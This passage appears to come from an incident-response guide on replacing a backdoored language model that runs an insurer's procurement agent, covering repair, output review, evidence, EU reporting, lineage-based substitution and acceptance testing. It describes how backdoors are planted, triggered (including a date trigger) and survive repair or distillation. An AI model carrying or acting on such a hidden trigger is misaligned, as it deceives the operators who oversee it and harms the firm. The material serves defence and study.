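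Researchers also count success differently. CROW, one of the repair methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison, cut the attack success rate on Gemma to 5% but lowered the model's performance on standard tests by nearly 15%. Under the Llama replication's criteria, a repair that substantially damaged the model would not count as successful. Repairing a backdoor that slants opinions may have no clear end point. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that defences could reduce the slant without fully restoring the model's original view.

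In all these studies, the researchers planted the original backdoor themselves, so they could use its trigger to measure how much of it remained after the repair. If the insurer doesn't know the trigger, it can apply the same repair but cannot measure whether it worked.

### When repair is reasonable

Repair makes sense when testers can reproduce the trigger and the company has a strong reason to keep the model, such as expensive fine-tuning that it can't easily repeat. The team should test the repaired model with the original trigger, variations on it and real tasks, using the same compressed format and hardware as the live application. It should test again after any later fine-tuning, since a suppressed backdoor can return. It has to repair or replace each model derived from the original separately.

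If the trigger is unknown, repair may lower the risk while the company prepares a replacement, but a repaired model isn't a good reason to restore an agent's permissions. A poisoned adapter rarely needs repair, because the company can detach it and train another on clean data. If the poison was in the company's own fine-tuning data, the company can remove the suspect examples and fine-tune a sound base model again. Replacing the whole model takes longer, but the company doesn't have to prove that suspect weights no longer contain a backdoor.

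### Reviewing what the model has already produced

None of these measures corrects earlier outputs. The review should cover the suspected revision's outputs from its first use until containment took effect, regardless of when the warning came. If the records don't show when an engineer installed the revision, the team should start from the earliest plausible date.

Logs are much more useful if they record which model file produced each output. Vaughan notes that Codex CLI doesn't do this and suggests adding a model identifier to each session's records. The logs should also include the operator's instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and system date, because any of these could contain the trigger. Vaughan cites an attack on an agent that succeeded 99.6% of the time once the system date reached 2026. Searching users' messages for a suspicious phrase would not have found that trigger.

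Suppose the insurer's agent handled 600 quotes on the September revision. The team could select outputs for review in three steps:

1. It finds 45 quotes that contain the suspected trigger, "consolidated freight", and checks all the resulting orders.
2. It runs the other 555 quotes through the June revision and checks the 30 for which the two revisions chose different suppliers.
3. It draws 100 of the remaining 525 at random and finds nothing wrong.

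Checking 100 orders in the third step doesn't show that the other 425 are sound. If 14 of the 525 orders were bad, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. If the team finds no bad orders in the sample, it can be about 95% confident that no more than 13 of the 525 are bad. If one bad order could cost £100,000, it may be worth checking the rest, starting with the largest.

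Different outputs need different corrections:

- **Merged code.** List every change the agent made during the period and read it line by line, starting with code that handles passwords, payments or outside data. Passing tests is weak evidence, since Mada's poisoned models fixed the requested flaw correctly every time.
- **Decisions.** Have someone decide the riskiest cases again from the original documents, without seeing the model's answer.
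- **Records.** Mark doubtful entries before correcting them, and follow the inventory's links to other applications that used them.
- **Training data.** Stop any training run that uses the model's outputs, and add the dataset to the list of suspects.
- **Distilled students.** Treat them as exposed and search for applications that run on them, even if the teacher is no longer in service.

The last two can spread the problem even after the company has removed the original model. If the insurer had trained a purchasing model on the agent's past choices, replacing the agent would leave that second model in place.

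### Evidence to keep

Someone should preserve the evidence before anyone deletes or repairs the model. Hubs remove malicious repositories, and without the original file the company can't repeat a test or check a later claim about the trigger. It should keep:

- the model file, adapters, chat template and settings, with their hashes
- the loading software, its version and details of the hardware
- prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, tool calls and approvals from the review period
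- network and access logs, which may show where an agent sent data
- dated copies of the warning, the hub's page and messages from suppliers
- a record of each containment step, including who took it and when

The company should move the model to read-only storage that no application can load from. It should also stop routine deletion of logs for the relevant period, since many systems discard detailed logs after a few weeks. The logs may contain customers' personal data, so the company needs to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

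### Who must be told

The company should tell the model's publisher and the hub as soon as it has credible evidence, giving the exact revision, file hash and steps to reproduce the behaviour. It should also tell suppliers and customers whose products or data may be affected. Sharing the trigger privately at first is safer, because publishing it would let others use the backdoor in applications still running the model.

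EU law can also require a report, depending on the company's role and what has happened. Finding that an application is exposed will not usually trigger this requirement on its own.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
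| DORA | Banks, most insurers and other financial firms | Major technology incidents | Normally within 24 hours, then further reports |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Little practical effect yet for most systems |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are already in force. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident has 24 hours to send a first alert and 72 hours to send the complete notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for the vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers send these reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

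These duties would apply to a software firm that sells a product containing the model, but not to the insurer for an agent it only uses internally. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a learned backdoor could qualify. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so a successful test in the firm's own laboratory would not be enough.

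ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) extends the duty to "stewards", organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, as far as they are involved in a product's development. The starting date is less certain, because ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says that stewards will use the platform "once applicable". A steward should confirm the date before assuming that it has no duty.

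The insurer is more likely to have to report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. A financial firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the firm must also tell them without undue delay. A backdoor that has caused no disruption or loss may not count as a major incident, but the firm can voluntarily report it as a significant threat if it qualifies as one.

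The AI Act is harder to apply because its timetable changed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the duties for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and lasts until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it seems to have little to apply to before then because section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

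The insurer's procurement agent would probably fall outside that list anyway, because the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. But if an agent leaked personal data, data-protection law could require a separate report, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

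## Switching an application to another model or agent

Moving the insurer's procurement agent to the June revision of Larch-8B is a stopgap. The insurer still needs a permanent replacement that does the job about as well and doesn't have the same backdoor.

### Choosing a substitute by lineage

To choose a substitute, the insurer lists every base model, merged model, adapter, teacher model and dataset that went into each candidate. It then makes the same list for the suspected model and looks for items that appear on both.

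| Candidate | What it shares with the suspected model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned version of the same revision, from any publisher | The weights it started from | Reject |
| A student of the same teacher | Behaviour learned from the teacher | Reject unless the poison entered elsewhere |
| Another model trained on the same dataset | Possibly the poisoned examples | Reject unless the poison entered elsewhere |
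| An earlier revision of the suspected model | Everything older than the poison | Use temporarily |
| A model with no known ancestor or dataset in common | Probably some public web text | Shortlist and test |

If Larch-8B's publisher is right that the poison came from the data it added in August, any model trained on that data is dangerous, whoever made it, but a model that only shares Larch-8B's teacher model may be safe. If the publisher couldn't identify the source of the poison, the insurer would have to reject both kinds of model.

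Large models usually share some training data because developers collect much of their text from the same public web, so the same 250 poisoned pages could reach several models. A rule against any overlap would rule out almost every candidate. The insurer should instead reject candidates that share a known component with the model being replaced, then test the rest for backdoors. It can start with the 100 pairs of quotes it wrote to test the phrase "consolidated freight".

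A replacement model from a different brand may still share the poisoned model's lineage. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites Bruckner, who found services with proprietary names whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of open-weight models. If a publisher won't say which models a candidate was built from, the lineage tests used for the inventory may reveal a link to the poisoned model, but they can't rule one out.

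### Four kinds of substitute

| Substitute | Main gains | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier revision | Same prompts and tools; ready within hours | It may contain the same poison and lacks later improvements |
| Another open model | Data stays in-house; testers can examine the weights; the company keeps its copy | The company must host and test it, and it may have a backdoor of its own |
| Hosted proprietary model | No hosting work; often more capable | Data leaves the company; the provider can change or withdraw the model; customers can't examine the weights |
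| Non-AI process | No model, so no learned backdoor | It costs staff time, and people make mistakes too |

A proprietary model has some protection that an open one lacks, because its developer can search the training data and a stranger can't upload an altered copy to the developer's service. But the customer has to trust that the developer has searched the data, and Souly and colleagues showed that a closed model can learn a backdoor during fine-tuning.

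A company that sends data to an outside provider may also have to accept new terms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began to require 30-day retention of customers' data for that model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A company that had approved Anthropic under earlier terms would have needed to review the new requirement before sending supplier prices to Fable. A closed model may cost more as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, where closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23.

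*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Before testing the candidates' answers, Verint rejected many of them in internal vetting because of bias, licensing or the cost of keeping data in the right region. It then rejected two open models from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product needed.

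No remaining candidate suited every use, so Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open model, as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involved files. A company replacing a poisoned model in this way would have to check the lineage of both models.

A non-AI replacement for the procurement agent might be a fixed rule that picks the cheapest approved supplier for routine orders and sends the rest to a buyer. This should cost less than buying everything by hand, so it is worth trying even as a permanent solution.

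### Changing the model or changing the agent

The insurer can keep its agent and change only the model inside it, or replace the whole agent, including its software, tools and memory. Changing the model is usually less work. Replacing the agent makes more sense if the supplier won't disclose the model or won't let the insurer choose another.

A new agent may be built on the same model the company is trying to replace. For example, Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 are built on Kimi K2.5, so a company that dropped Kimi K2.5 after a warning would still depend on it if it moved its developers to either one. A vendor can also change the model behind its product without the customer doing anything. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's maker told two US congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The insurer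 should therefore check which models the exact version it would use was built on, and ask the vendor for notice of changes.

Keeping the agent has a different danger, because material that the old model produced may continue to influence the new one:

| What remains | How it carries the old model's influence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The old model may have noted that an overpriced supplier is "preferred" | Start with an empty memory and add only facts that someone has checked |
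| Saved examples | The prompt may include past orders for the new model to imitate | Replace them with orders that a buyer has checked |
| Cached answers | The software may return an old answer without calling the new model | Clear the cache at the moment of the switch |
| Adapters | An adapter may have learned from the old model's output | Train a new one on checked data |

None of this material contains the backdoor itself, except perhaps an adapter, but it can lead a sound model to repeat the backdoor's results. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found a mild form of this effect when an agent switched models but kept its saved state. In some cases, the new model's compliance rate under pressure was closer to the old model's normal rate than to its own. The models' rates differed by only about three percentage points, and the experiment didn't involve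 a backdoor. The table's precautions are therefore based mainly on how agents work.

Switching models often means rewriting parts of the prompt. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output and the conventions of a particular model. In tests at Amazon, the task description carried over reliably, but the other two parts often needed changes.

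Tools can also make switching harder. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that providers' own formats for calling tools still have to be converted. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, reduces the conversion work but doesn't standardise how each product handles logins.

The insurer also has to set the new agent's permissions, since the product's defaults may be broader than the old agent's limits. It should issue new credentials and revoke the old ones so that a forgotten copy of the old agent can't keep placing orders. Until the new agent passes its tests, it should only draft actions, like the old one.

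### What switching costs

The broadest evidence comes from models that providers retired for ordinary reasons. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 to official announcements. For models that had already shut down, the size of a typical change depended heavily on the kind of application:

| Application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
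|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications needed the most work because fine-tuning done on one model doesn't carry over to another. Developers had to edit source code in 94% of cases, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it.

These figures probably understate the work of switching away from a poisoned lineage. They exclude testing time, and only 8% of the changes with a stated destination were to another provider. Companies seem to have little practice at changing providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

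Researchers disagree about how much prompts must change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call the performance loss from reusing a prompt on another model "common and severe". But Casey and colleagues found that Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reused prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the others, and accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 1.4% on average.

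The disagreement comes partly from the choice of comparison. Wang and colleagues compared a reused prompt with one optimised for the new model, so the loss they measured includes improvements that a company switching models never had. A company replacing a model it suspects is poisoned mainly needs to know whether the application still does its job.

Even a small drop in accuracy can matter in software that depends on exact output. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search product whose old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some failures involved database columns that didn't exist. GPT-4.1 passed every test after the prompts were rewritten with explicit rules and examples.

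Rewriting prompts by hand can take a lot of work for little gain. Venkataraman and colleagues report that experts spent about 60 person-days per model on prompts for extracting product details. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the unchanged prompt scored 75.1 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, and the experts' text prompt scored 76.6. On Nova Premier, the experts' version scored slightly lower than the unchanged one. An automated method matched the experts with two days of human oversight, although each run took between one and six days. The insurer should therefore try its old prompt first, fix any problems with the output format, and do a full rewrite only if tests show a loss that matters.

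### The acceptance test

An acceptance test measures whether the new model is good enough at the job. It needs an answer key prepared by people. Verint could use its old model as the standard for acceptable quality. But if the insurer used the suspected model's choices as the correct answers, a substitute would score higher for repeating the choices an attacker had planted.

Suppose buyers prepare two sets of 400 past quotes. The old model gets 92% of one set right, and the new model gets 90% of the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty in such a difference, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two scores and *n* is the number of tasks per model:

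**Margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

With these scores, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.000184 + 0.000225), or about four percentage points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −6 to +2 points. The new model could be slightly better, or it could be six points worse, which at 200 quotes a month would mean 12 more wrong orders.

The interval includes zero, but this does not show that the models are equally good. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that testers should decide before seeing the results how large a loss they can tolerate, and accept the new model only if the interval excludes a loss that large. If the insurer can tolerate a loss of up to three points, the new model fails this test.

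Giving both models the same 400 quotes makes the test more precise, because an unusually hard quote then counts against both. The scores would still be 368 and 360 correct answers. Suppose the new model gets 19 quotes wrong that the old one got right, and 11 right that the old one got wrong. If *b* is the number lost and *c* the number gained, the margin is:

**Margin = 1.96 × √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n**

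This gives about 2.7 points, so the interval narrows to between −4.7 and +0.7. A loss of three points is still possible, but a loss of six now looks unlikely. If the two-point gap and the rate of disagreement stayed the same, the insurer would need about 2,900 shared quotes to rule out a three-point loss. With a separate set of quotes for each model, it would need about 6,300 per set.

The benefit of testing both models on the same quotes depends on how similar their mistakes are. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 66 of the 400 quotes, and using the same quotes would not narrow the interval. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that on a 164-question programming test, testers need a gap of 11 points to show a real difference between two models that each score about 50% if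 they ignore that both models answered the same questions, and eight points if they account for it. Averaging several answers to each question as well reduced this to between two and four points.

When tasks are related, the result is less certain than these formulas suggest. Ten quotes from one supplier may all contain the same awkward table, so they provide less information than ten from different suppliers. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the margin.

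An average can also hide serious losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. One upgrade raised the average score on an instruction-following test by 1.9 points, but the new model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. The insurer should read the 19 quotes that the new model lost, because losing 19 small stationery orders matters less than losing one large contract.

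The same study shows why the insurer should distinguish wrong decisions from wrong formatting. In a later upgrade, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 when the marker ignored minor formatting differences. A clearer prompt or a small conversion program might fix these formatting errors. Until they are fixed, they matter as much as wrong decisions, because a purchasing system can't process an order it can't read.

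### Redirecting calls and trying the new model

If the agent reaches its model through a gateway under a fixed name, such as "procurement-prod", an engineer can point that name to a different model without changing the agent's code. The insurer can make the switch in stages:

1. Send a copy of every quote to the new model, but record its choices without acting on them.
2. Let the new model handle 10% of quotes, chosen at random. Keep each quote with one model from start to finish.
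3. Raise the share to 50% and then 100% if the results stay within limits set in advance.
4. Block the suspected model's address, so that any program still calling it fails visibly.

The insurer has to decide in advance where calls will go if the trial fails. When an ordinary upgrade fails, engineers return to the model they have just replaced. Here that model is the suspected September revision, so calls must instead go back to the June revision with the manager's checks, or to manual buying. Venkataraman and colleagues stop a prompt change if quality falls by more than a set tolerance or too many outputs break the required format, and a similar rule would work for a change of model.

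At 200 quotes a month, a 10% trial covers only 20. If the new model makes a serious mistake on 5% of quotes, there is a 36% chance that none of those 20 will have one. The first stage is more informative for an application like this one because it covers every quote without risking an order.

Some failures produce no error message. Kim found that in about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the retired model's failure, for example by returning an empty result. One program for identifying animal breeds always answered "Golden Retriever". The insurer should make the agent stop when a model call fails, and should look for sudden runs of identical answers.

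A gateway lets a team redirect an application to another model but doesn't ensure that they do it in time. Only 3% of the changes in Kim's data came from applications that already used a gateway or similar layer. Of these changes, 70% came after the old model had shut down, compared with 72% of changes in applications without such a layer. The median change added 20 lines in applications with a layer and eight in those without, which doesn't clearly support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the fix smaller. However, the applications with a layer may have been more complex. A gateway also concentrates risk because it may hold credentials for every provider, as LiteLLM's users discovered.

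### A sudden withdrawal in June 2026

Companies that used Anthropic's newest models had to switch without notice in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer.

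As Anthropic understood it, the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the reported method was too narrow to justify a recall. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Customers were therefore without the models for more than two weeks.

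Even with generous notice, many applications might not have been switched in time. Kim found that when Anthropic retired older models with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the resulting code changes came after the shutdown.

Customers still had an easy fallback, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available (Fortune, 2026). A company could keep its provider, contract and much of its software. After a poisoning warning, however, switching to another model from the same developer could be a poor choice, because the two may share training data or a teacher model. A company therefore needs a second fallback that has a separate lineage and does not depend on the same provider.

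An open-weight model protects against this kind of withdrawal because the provider can't switch off a copy that runs on the company's own servers. This also makes a poisoned copy harder to remove, since only the company can switch it off.

### A rehearsal to time

The insurer can find out how quickly it could switch by practising on an ordinary working day. Someone announces an invented warning about a model in use, starts a clock and records when the team reaches each of these points:

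| Task | Stop the clock when |
|---|---|
| Find the exposed applications | Every owner has confirmed or corrected the list |
| Restrict the agent | A test order fails without a manager's approval |
| Redirect its calls | The logs show the substitute answering and no calls to the old model |
| Clear old material | A test quote produces a fresh answer from an empty memory |
| Run the acceptance test | The team has compared the result with its tolerance |
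| Work without AI | Buyers have processed ten quotes by hand |
| Reverse the switch | The agent runs on the agreed fallback |

The team should use test accounts for orders. It should also block the old model's address for an hour to expose programs that bypass the gateway. The exercise should include one application from a supplier, because waiting for the supplier to name its model may take longer than all the technical work.

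Restricting the agent quickly matters most. On the insurer's earlier estimate, the expected cost of each day without restrictions is about £240, and far more once someone has published a working trigger. Replacing the model can take weeks, as long as the restrictions hold until then.

Experience alone doesn't seem to make teams act before a shutdown. Kim found that in 85 projects that had faced at least two retirements, 73% of changes came after the shutdown, both the first time and in later retirements, though the later fixes arrived sooner. The insurer should give each delay an owner and a deadline, then repeat the exercise when the engineer who runs the gateway is on holiday.
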